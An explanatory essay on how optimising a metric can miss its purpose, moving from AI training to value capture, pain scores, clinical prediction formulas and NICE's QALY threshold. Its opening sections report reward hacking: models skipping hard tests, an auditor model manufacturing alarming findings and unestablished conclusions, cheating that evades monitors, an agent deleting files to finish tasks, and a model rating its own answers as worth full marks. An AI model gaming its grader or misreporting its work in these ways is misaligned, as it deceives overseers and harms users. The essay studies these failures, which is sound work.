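A habit can become common during training because it earns reward in many settings. Suppose a narrow habit, such as skipping the hard tests in one kind of programming exercise, starts out 100 times as common as the general habit of working out what the grader rewards, and each episode in which a habit earns reward makes it 1 per cent more common. If all 1,000 training episodes use the same exercise, both habits grow equally and the narrow one keeps its lead. If the episodes are spread evenly over ten kinds of exercise, each with its own narrow habit, each narrow habit earns reward in only 100 episodes, while the general habit earns it in all 1,000. The general habit ends up about 77 times as common as any narrow one.

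*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant by the end, however rare it was at the start. In December 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, in which Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research set out a more general framework. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, and they tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

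Sincere helpfulness also earns high reward across varied environments if the grader is accurate, so variety alone doesn't favour pleasing the grader over helping the user. Pleasing the grader has an advantage when the grader makes mistakes, because a reward-seeking model earns extra reward from them and a sincerely helpful one does not. Better graders should therefore weaken the pressure towards reward-seeking, but a capable model may find mistakes that its developers missed.

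### Replacing a score that models have gamed

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), a study at Anthropic, gives a detailed example of repairing a metric. Rosu and Wang wanted to train a small model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first rewarded this auditor for how concerning its findings were. In a second attempt, they planted a hidden behaviour in each model under investigation and gave a yes-or-no reward. Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to announce conclusions it hadn't established.

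They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and choose the better one. This method proved harder to game. A comparison contains less information than a score because it gives only an order, but it is easier for the judge to make. Half of the training used models with nothing planted in them, to discourage false alarms. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for a much larger model, and its score for avoiding false alarms held at 99.6. As audit quality improved, the realism of its investigations also rose, from 4.6 to 14.0, although the reward did not count realism separately.

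A developer who lowers a model's reward whenever a monitor detects cheating may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out this risk and tests an alternative, which confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters and deletes those parameters after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could prevent even cheating that the monitors had not detected.

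### Principles in words

If scores are easily gamed, developers might do better to state what they value in words. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The aim is for models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

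This is a smaller step towards independent moral judgement than it may appear. The Spec is founded on faithfulness to human intent and keeps a chain of command that settles which instructions apply when they conflict. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI explained that benefiting humanity was the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons. Such examples don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases.

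Words can distinguish an honest but careless model from a careful but dishonest one, a difference that a total score loses. The Spec also sets firm safety boundaries, which resemble the constraints that protect goods the metric omits in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

But if a written principle affects behaviour through training in which a grader marks how well each response fits the Spec, the system is optimising a number again. Under the Spec, facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A grader can easily see whether a response offers the user options, but not whether the user makes better decisions a month later. Training on such marks could produce a model that keeps offering options even when they don't help the user.

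The honesty tests on o3 show an extreme version of this conflict. One copy of the model had learned that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty and that its grader rewards finishing the task. The stated principle conflicted with the score, and the late version's behaviour depended heavily on the score. A model can therefore learn what its developers say they want and still act on what it has learned the grader rewards. The tested versions had no safety training, so the result doesn't show how OpenAI's released models would behave.

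OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully live up to the revised Spec and is exploring new training methods to help them internalise its principles, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) reports, citing Reuters. There is some evidence that training can improve more than performance on a particular test. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations, and found that the improvement extended to domains outside the training and persisted when people tried to undermine it. This is encouraging, because a model that had only learned the quirks of its training tasks should not have improved on anything else. However, a model that had learned to produce whatever a grader rewards might also have improved everywhere, and it would be hard to distinguish from a model that had acquired the traits using ordinary benchmarks alone.

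Written principles are still subject to Goodhart's law if training scores behaviour. Their main advantage is that people can check the behaviour against the principles instead of relying only on the score. A user who has read that the model should help people choose for themselves, but who is given too many options to consider, can see that something has gone wrong even when the model scores highly.

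### Noticing when the metric has gone wrong

A system that optimises a metric is certain to miss the point only under conditions like those of the theorem, where the metric is fixed, goods compete and the system never stops. Stopping early or revising the metric can prevent this. Both require someone to notice that true value has begun to fall, and people's chances of noticing vary greatly. If a hospital pursues low pain scores too hard, adult patients who can speak may complain that they are drowsy or still in pain. If an agent deletes files to finish its tasks faster, a user will eventually look for one of them.

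With machine feelings, there may be no sign that a metric has failed. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy experiment in which a small language model answered questions, many of them about itself, and then rated each answer from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria. The ratings served as the reward for the answers. Before training, the model always denied having feelings or being conscious. After training, many versions from the 60 runs claimed one or the other, and a few claimed to be suffering. Some of the versions that made these claims just said yes to every question, and in one run the model learned to praise its own answer as complete and worth full marks.

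Almost nobody would take these claims as evidence of feeling, given how they arose. But if a developer trained a model to score higher or lower on a scale of machine consciousness, there would be no patient complaint or missing file to reveal an error. The developer could not tell whether training had made the score more or less accurate, and so would not know when to stop. Optimisation is therefore likely to move scores for machine consciousness away from what they are meant to measure, even if hospitals can learn to avoid this with pain scores.

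## People who judge by a metric, in experiments and in practice

People can remember what a score is for and ignore it when the result is silly. Defenders of metrics often rely on this. They agree that a pain rating or a cost per patient leaves things out, but say the doctor or committee will consider what is missing. Researchers have studied whether people actually do this.

### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher Nguyen (2024) describes John and Shelley, who toured Europe with an old friend while wearing Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They turned down the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they were behind on the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship; the step count was just clearer than the other things they cared about.

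Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, happens when three conditions hold:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. Their surroundings, often an institution, offer an explicit version of some value, usually simplified, standardised or turned into a number.
3. That version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

The person may consent to all of this and still describe their values as before. A scholar can sincerely say they care about truth while judging every article they write by how often others cite it. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the metric takes over how the person applies the value.

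Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings in *US News & World Report*. Before the rankings, applicants compared schools with different missions and had to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most of the applicants whose online discussions Espeland and Sauder read simply wanted the highest-ranked school. Schools that served poor local communities fell in the rankings, then lost donations and applicants, and most gave up their missions. Nguyen thinks the schools may have kept their values and given in to pressure, but many of the applicants had let the ranking decide what they valued.

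Large organisations, charities as much as tax offices, have an innocent reason to prefer such measures. They need information that people in different places can read in the same way and add up, and they get it by removing whatever takes local knowledge to interpret. The historian Theodore Porter uses land as an example. English officials once measured it in hides, and a hide was enough land to support an average family. A king who gave each soldier a hide gave each a living, whereas ten acres might be a good farm in a river valley and useless on a moor. But only local people could say how much land made a hide, while a distant clerk could check a measurement in acres.

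Nguyen thinks adopting such a measure as one's own value is harmful because the measure fits the person badly. People work out what suits them by trying things and noticing whether they feel absorbed or bored. Nguyen was miserable while trying ever harder grades of rock climbs, and happy after switching to climbing gracefully. Someone who lives by a step count can't adjust it this way, because the manufacturer decides what counts as a step.

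Nguyen exempts proxies that people keep under reflective control. Someone may pursue a step target as a rough stand-in for feeling well, ask after a few months whether they do feel better, and drop the target if they don't. They are then still guided by their own richer idea of health. This exemption makes Nguyen's view more moderate than the usual complaint about metrics, but also harder to test. Nguyen has met many people who started wearing a Fitbit for their health and found years later that they had forgotten about their health. An observer could look for the clearest sign of control, which is that a person sometimes acts against the number.

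The evidence behind the theory comes mostly from interviews, histories and observation. It shows that value capture happens, but not how common it is compared with controlled use, or whether captured people are worse off. Someone who would otherwise never exercise may gain more from a crude target than they lose because it doesn't quite fit them. Nguyen accepts that such a target is sometimes worth the loss and suggests "value federalism", in which people share precise targets for things like vaccination and work out the value of music or fitness for themselves.

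### Giving more weight to whatever has a number

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants. In the typical experiment, people chose between two options, each better on one of two attributes. A randomly chosen half saw the first attribute as a number and the second as words, icons or bars, and the other half saw the reverse. If the format made no difference, the two groups would choose a given option equally often.

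| Choice (participants) | Option | Chose it when its stronger attribute was a number | Chose it when its weaker attribute was a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel (1,000) | Better rated, dearer | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern (1,000) | Better at management, worse at calculus | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site (1,000) | Better connected, less sustainable | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Worker, for real pay (1,000) | Better at maths, worse at judging angles | 66.5% | 54.5% |
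| Charity, national sample (602) | Better finances, worse culture | 56.0% | 25.9% |

Chang and colleagues call this pattern "quantification fixation". Its size in these five experiments ranged from 0.25 to 0.62 on Cohen's *h*, a measure of the gap between two proportions. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

In the conference experiment, the effect persisted even though everyone had a key explaining that 5 meant "excellent" and 3 meant "moderate", so it didn't arise because the numbers were more informative. Nor did people seem to infer that the attribute with a number was the important one. When asked about a choice of restaurants, 72 per cent said that cost mattered more than travel time if cost had the number, and 76 per cent said so if travel time had it. Their choices changed depending on which attribute had the number, but their stated priorities stayed about the same, which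 looks like a brief, mild version of application capture.

An experiment with 2,000 people suggests that mixing numbers and words biases people towards the attribute given as a number. Participants had to promote one of two software engineers. One was more likely to rise through the company, and the other was more likely to stay. The share who chose the one more likely to rise was 27.9 per cent when everything was in numbers and 32.7 per cent when everything was in words, a difference that chance could explain. The share was 44.2 per cent when only the chance of rising was given as a number, and 21.8 per cent when only the chance of staying was. A report that described every attribute in words would have avoided the bias just as well as one that used only numbers.

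The likely cause is that numbers are easy to compare. Chang and colleagues asked 2,000 people to choose between two plans for a park, one more beneficial and one more efficient. When the scores were easy to read, such as 75/100, showing benefit rather than efficiency as a number raised support for the more beneficial plan from 75.0 to 84.1 per cent. When the scores were awkward, such as 51/68, the same switch lowered support from 78.4 to 72.7 per cent. People who felt at ease with numbers showed more of the bias, while skill with numbers made no detectable difference. These results fit Nguyen's earlier suggestion that people trust numbers too much because they process them easily.

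Whether the bias does harm depends on which attribute is shown as a number. In the hiring task, participants earned five cents for every trivia question their chosen worker answered correctly. Maths scores predicted trivia scores better than angle scores did. People who saw the angle scores as numbers earned 26 cents on average, and people who saw the maths scores as numbers earned 28.

These were single choices with little at stake, and they can't show a lasting change in anyone's values. An attempt to repeat the charity experiment through social media advertisements, with a $1,000 donation, recruited only 236 of the planned 1,000 people. The shift was in the expected direction, from 35.6 to 48.3 per cent, but chance could explain it (*p* = 0.065). Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone’s Decision, Use Numbers* gives the more serious example of a patient with terminal cancer choosing a treatment,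 where life expectancy is given as a number and quality of life usually isn't.

### Pain as the fifth vital sign

In the mid-1990s, doctors were leaving so much pain untreated that James Campbell, president of the American Pain Society, urged nurses to record it routinely as a fifth vital sign, alongside temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure. The US veterans' hospital system adopted the idea in 1999. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, began requiring them to assess every patient's pain. Some hospitals also tied treatment to patients' pain ratings. From 2012, Medicare, the public insurer, based part of its payments to hospitals on patient surveys, which included questions about how well staff had controlled pain.

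Richard Mularski and colleagues compared care before and after the change at one veterans' clinic. According to Wellbery (2006), in *Tips from Other Journals*, they reviewed 20 visits per physician, picked at random from 100 consecutive visits. They found no improvement on any of their measures. Doctors prescribed a new painkiller at 8.7 per cent of visits before and 11.0 per cent after, a difference that chance could explain. About half of the patients who reported substantial pain got no new treatment for it at that visit. These doctors seem to have ignored the number instead of being captured by it.

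Hugo Vila and colleagues studied a cancer hospital in Florida that had introduced a rule linking treatment to the 0 to 10 pain rating. Patients were more satisfied with their pain relief, but cases of dangerous over-sedation from opioids rose from 11.0 to 24.5 per 100,000 days of inpatient care. In 94 per cent of those cases, staff had noted beforehand on the chart that the patient was becoming less alert. These notes should have stopped the next dose, but the rule was based only on the rating.

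At another hospital, Peter Frasco and colleagues found that the average opioid dose around surgery rose between 2000 and 2002 from about 40 to 47 milligrams of morphine or its equivalent, without longer stays in the recovery room. The higher dose presumably relieved pain in some of these patients, so more opioid is not harmful in itself.

None of these studies can isolate the effect of the rating, because they compare a hospital with its own past while much else was changing. The maker of OxyContin, a strong opioid, had been promoting it heavily since 1996, medical boards had relaxed their guidance, and American doctors were already prescribing more opioids before 2001. The Florida hospital also introduced the rating together with a dosing rule based on it, so the rule may have caused the harm. Researchers could have separated the two effects by introducing ratings in some hospitals before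 others, with and without a dosing rule, but nobody did this.

The Joint Commission defended itself by saying it had required hospitals to assess pain, not to prescribe opioids or bring every pain score down to zero. The financial incentive may also have been weaker than critics assumed. Across 47 Michigan hospitals, Jay Lee and colleagues found no link between how much opioid a hospital prescribed after surgery and how patients rated its pain care. Overprescribing would therefore not have raised the ratings, although some doctors may have believed it would. Medicare decided in 2016 to remove the pain questions from its payment formula, but opioid prescribing had been falling since about 2012, so that change doesn't isolate the effect of the payments either.

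### Formulas against experts

Even when people misuse a number, they may do worse without one. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether a clinician or a formula predicts better from the same facts about a person. He found about twenty studies, and the formula did at least as well in nearly all of them.

William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies in 2000, on outcomes ranging from success in training to medical diagnosis. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 of them, the experts in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. On average, the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Their advantage was larger when the experts had access to an interview. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar modest advantage for formulas in mental health in 2006. The gap is larger in hiring. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues pooled studies in which managers and formulas had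 used the same information, and found that the formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 for the managers' predictions.

These results are about combining information, whereas Nussbaum was concerned with noticing it. Formulas do better largely because they give the same answer whenever the facts are the same. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even crude formulas that give every factor equal weight often beat experts. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to the judgements of each of 29 clinicians, who had tried to tell from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinician they modelled.

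Many ethical decisions involve a prediction, such as whether an operation will leave someone in pain or whether a prisoner will reoffend, and the research applies directly to these predictions. It helps much less with weighing a person's comfort against their independence, because no later outcome can prove one weighting right. Someone could still fit a formula to an ethics committee's past decisions, as Goldberg did with clinicians, and it would apply the committee's usual priorities more consistently than the members do. But it would also lose the committee's departures from those priorities. Goldberg had the true diagnoses, so he could tell that the clinicians' departures were mostly errors. An ethics committee's departures might be its best decisions, and nobody would have an outcome to check them against.

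Perhaps the closest thing to a test in ethics concerns decisions for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies of patients who could still answer, and found that relatives guessed correctly 68 per cent of the time. William Smucker and colleagues found that assuming the patient would want what most people want was about as accurate as asking a relative. This is good evidence about what patients would choose, but it doesn't settle who should decide, because some people would rather have a relative decide, even if the relative gets it wrong.

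### Putting a number on a year of life

The best-documented attempt to use a metric to inform decisions without determining them is in British health care. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) assesses which treatments the National Health Service (NHS) in England should pay for, using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines length and quality of life. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead as 0.

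To value a year in poorer health, researchers ask patients about their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. A set of weights then turns the answers into a single value, as NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains. The weights come from the public. In a British survey in the 1990s, people said how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in some worse state. If someone answers eight, the worse state gets a value of 0.8. With the weights from that survey, moderate pain with no other problems has a value of 0.796 and extreme pain 0.264.

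Now take a drug that reduces extreme pain to moderate pain for the last four years of a patient's life. The patient gains

4 × (0.796 − 0.264) = 2.13 QALYs.

If the drug costs £60,000 more than current treatment, the NHS pays about £28,200 for each QALY. (NICE also discounts future costs and benefits, which this example ignores.)

The same 2.13 QALYs could come from giving another patient, in moderate pain, 2.7 more years of life, or from giving a hundred people about eight extra days each in full health. Most people would not think these three outcomes equally good, though they have the same QALY value. The QALY omits anything the questionnaire doesn't cover, such as loneliness or the strain on a husband who does the caring. Its weights are also averages, so they may differ greatly from the trade-off a particular patient would accept for relief.

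On the other hand, the QALY addresses one problem that Chang and colleagues found. If only survival had a number, a committee would probably give it too much weight, but the QALY also puts a number on quality of life.

### How NICE uses the number

Under the current manual, NICE's committees have no exact limit above which they must reject a treatment. If it costs less than £25,000 per QALY, they normally base their decision on the cost-effectiveness estimate, and if they reject it, they must explain their doubts about the model or the evidence. Between £25,000 and £35,000, they must refer explicitly to how certain the estimate is, to benefits that the QALY misses, and to health inequalities. Above £35,000, they need a stronger case for approving the treatment as its cost per QALY rises.

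Committees can also give extra weight to QALYs for people with severe conditions. NICE measures severity by how much future health patients lose under current treatment, both in QALYs and as a proportion of the health they would otherwise expect. It applies whichever measure gives the higher weight.

| Weight | Share of future health lost | QALYs lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 0.85 | Less than 12 |
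| 1.2 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 12 to 18 |
| 1.7 | At least 0.95 | At least 18 |

The patients in the example have 1.06 QALYs left (4 × 0.264). If people their age could normally expect 10, the patients lose 8.94 QALYs, or 89 per cent of their future health. The absolute loss doesn't qualify for extra weight, but the proportional loss qualifies for a weight of 1.2. This raises the gain to 2.55 weighted QALYs and lowers the cost to about £23,500 per weighted QALY, which is below the lower threshold.

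The manual calls for the net health benefit to show how much health other patients lose because of such a weight. The net health benefit is the health gained minus the health the NHS could have obtained elsewhere for the same money. If £25,000 buys a QALY elsewhere, £60,000 buys 2.4.

| Assumed cost of a QALY elsewhere | Net benefit without the weight | Net benefit with the weight |
|---|---|---|
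| £25,000 | −0.27 | +0.15 |
| £35,000 | +0.41 | +0.84 |

In the first row, the drug reduces the nation's total health unless the committee gives extra weight to severe illness. The committee may still recommend the drug, since the manual says there is a moral case for valuing these gains more highly, but it can see how much health other people would lose.

In practice, Helen Dakin and colleagues found in 2015 that cost-effectiveness alone correctly predicted 82 per cent of NICE's decisions. A treatment's chance of rejection reached 50 per cent only at about £40,000 per QALY, well above the official range at the time. Charlton (2022), in *Normative grounds for NICE decision-making*, reviewed 29 studies and identified ten other factors that had influenced decisions, including rarity, clinical need and pressure from interested parties. Many of those studies covered appraisals from before 2009,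 under older rules.

The exceptions make the system kinder to the patients who benefit, but the same money could have helped others. Huseyin Naci and colleagues estimated that the new drugs NICE recommended from 2000 to 2020 gave patients about 3.75 million QALYs, while spending the same money on existing NHS services would have produced about 5 million. Their calculation assumes that the NHS can gain a QALY elsewhere for about £15,000. If that is right, the pain drug has a net benefit of −1.87 QALYs without the severity weight, and even the lower threshold is too high. The people who lose are hard to picture because nobody knows which of them would have had a shorter wait for a scan, so a strictly applied threshold protects them better than a sympathetic committee does.

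The government, rather than the formula or the committee, decides what a QALY is worth. NICE raised its range in 2026 because the government decided it should, and expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year as a result, on top of about 70. When ministers proposed a power to direct NICE on the threshold, 40 per cent of the written responses raised concerns about political interference, according to the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations*. NICE answers that an elected government should decide how much a tax-funded service spends. That is reasonable, but it means a number that looks technical depends on a political choice.

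The threshold also gives the NHS a reason to refuse a high price. In *NICE fails to approve lenacapavir for HIV PrEP*, Collins (2026) criticises NICE's September 2026 decision against a twice-yearly injection that prevents almost all HIV transmission. Collins blames the price and says the science was not in question. The American list price is $28,000 a year, while generic manufacturers have promised to supply poor countries for $40. If NICE always approved drugs with such large benefits, whatever their price, the manufacturer would have little reason to charge less.

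### What keeps a number in a supporting role

A metric's gaps are a reason to give people the final say only if they overrule it mainly because of what it leaves out, and not because of their own errors and prejudices. That requirement suggests four safeguards.

The first is a power to override, without which nobody can act on what the metric omits. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema on Friday, as he nearly always does. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. Researchers have tested overrides a good deal, with mixed results:

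- Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test. Managers who overruled its recommendations more often ended up hiring people who left sooner.
- Victoria Angelova and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its advice on bail. The rest did better.
- Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-protection hotline where a fault had made some risk scores wrong. Staff were more likely to overrule those scores than the correct ones.

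The hotline staff had other information about each family, so they could notice when a score made no sense. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone, but when people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone. An override is therefore most useful to someone who knows something relevant that the metric doesn't include, and a general belief in one's own judgement is a poor reason to use it.

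When a committee records its reasons for overriding a metric, others can tell whether it knew a relevant fact that the metric missed or was prejudiced. NICE's committees publish their reasons, and companies and patient groups can appeal. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they expect to explain their decision process to an audience whose views they don't know. But explaining can also distort judgment. When Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to rate five strawberry jams, those who first analysed their reasons agreed much less with experts than the other students did. They probably focused on whatever was easy to put into words, which is close to the bias that recorded reasons are supposed to correct. A committee should therefore be free to write that a patient's account moved it, even if it can't say exactly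 why.

The third safeguard is regular revision. NICE argued for replacing the quality-of-life weights from the 1990s because the population, medicine and attitudes to health had all changed, and it adopted new ones in August 2026. The change matters a great deal to some patients. In *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, OHE expects treatments that extend life to fare better on average than those that improve its quality. Lamb (2026), writing for the drug industry's trade body in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, wants close monitoring for that reason. Before NICE adopted the new weights, researchers tested them on 39 past decisions. The test showed how the estimates would change, but it couldn't show whether the new decisions will be better, because that depends on values.

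Finally, nobody should earn a reward by raising the number. The payments linked to pain surveys are a warning, though the evidence about their effects is weak. Removing rewards may not be enough. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life, and its makers issued it with a long report on its limits. Nguyen, drawing on the work of the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, writes that governments largely ignored the report and became determined to climb the ranking, although no money depended on their rank.

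NICE can't meet this condition, because a drug company gains a great deal if its product comes in under the threshold, and the company usually supplies the economic model. In 2006, Chaim Bell and colleagues examined 494 published cost-effectiveness studies. The odds of reporting a cost below $50,000 per QALY were about three times as high for industry-funded studies as for the others. Companies may fund studies of drugs that are good value, but the pattern is still a reason for suspicion. NICE has an independent group check each company's analysis. Where a reward is unavoidable, a workable rule is that the people who stand to gain from a number should not be the only ones who calculate it.
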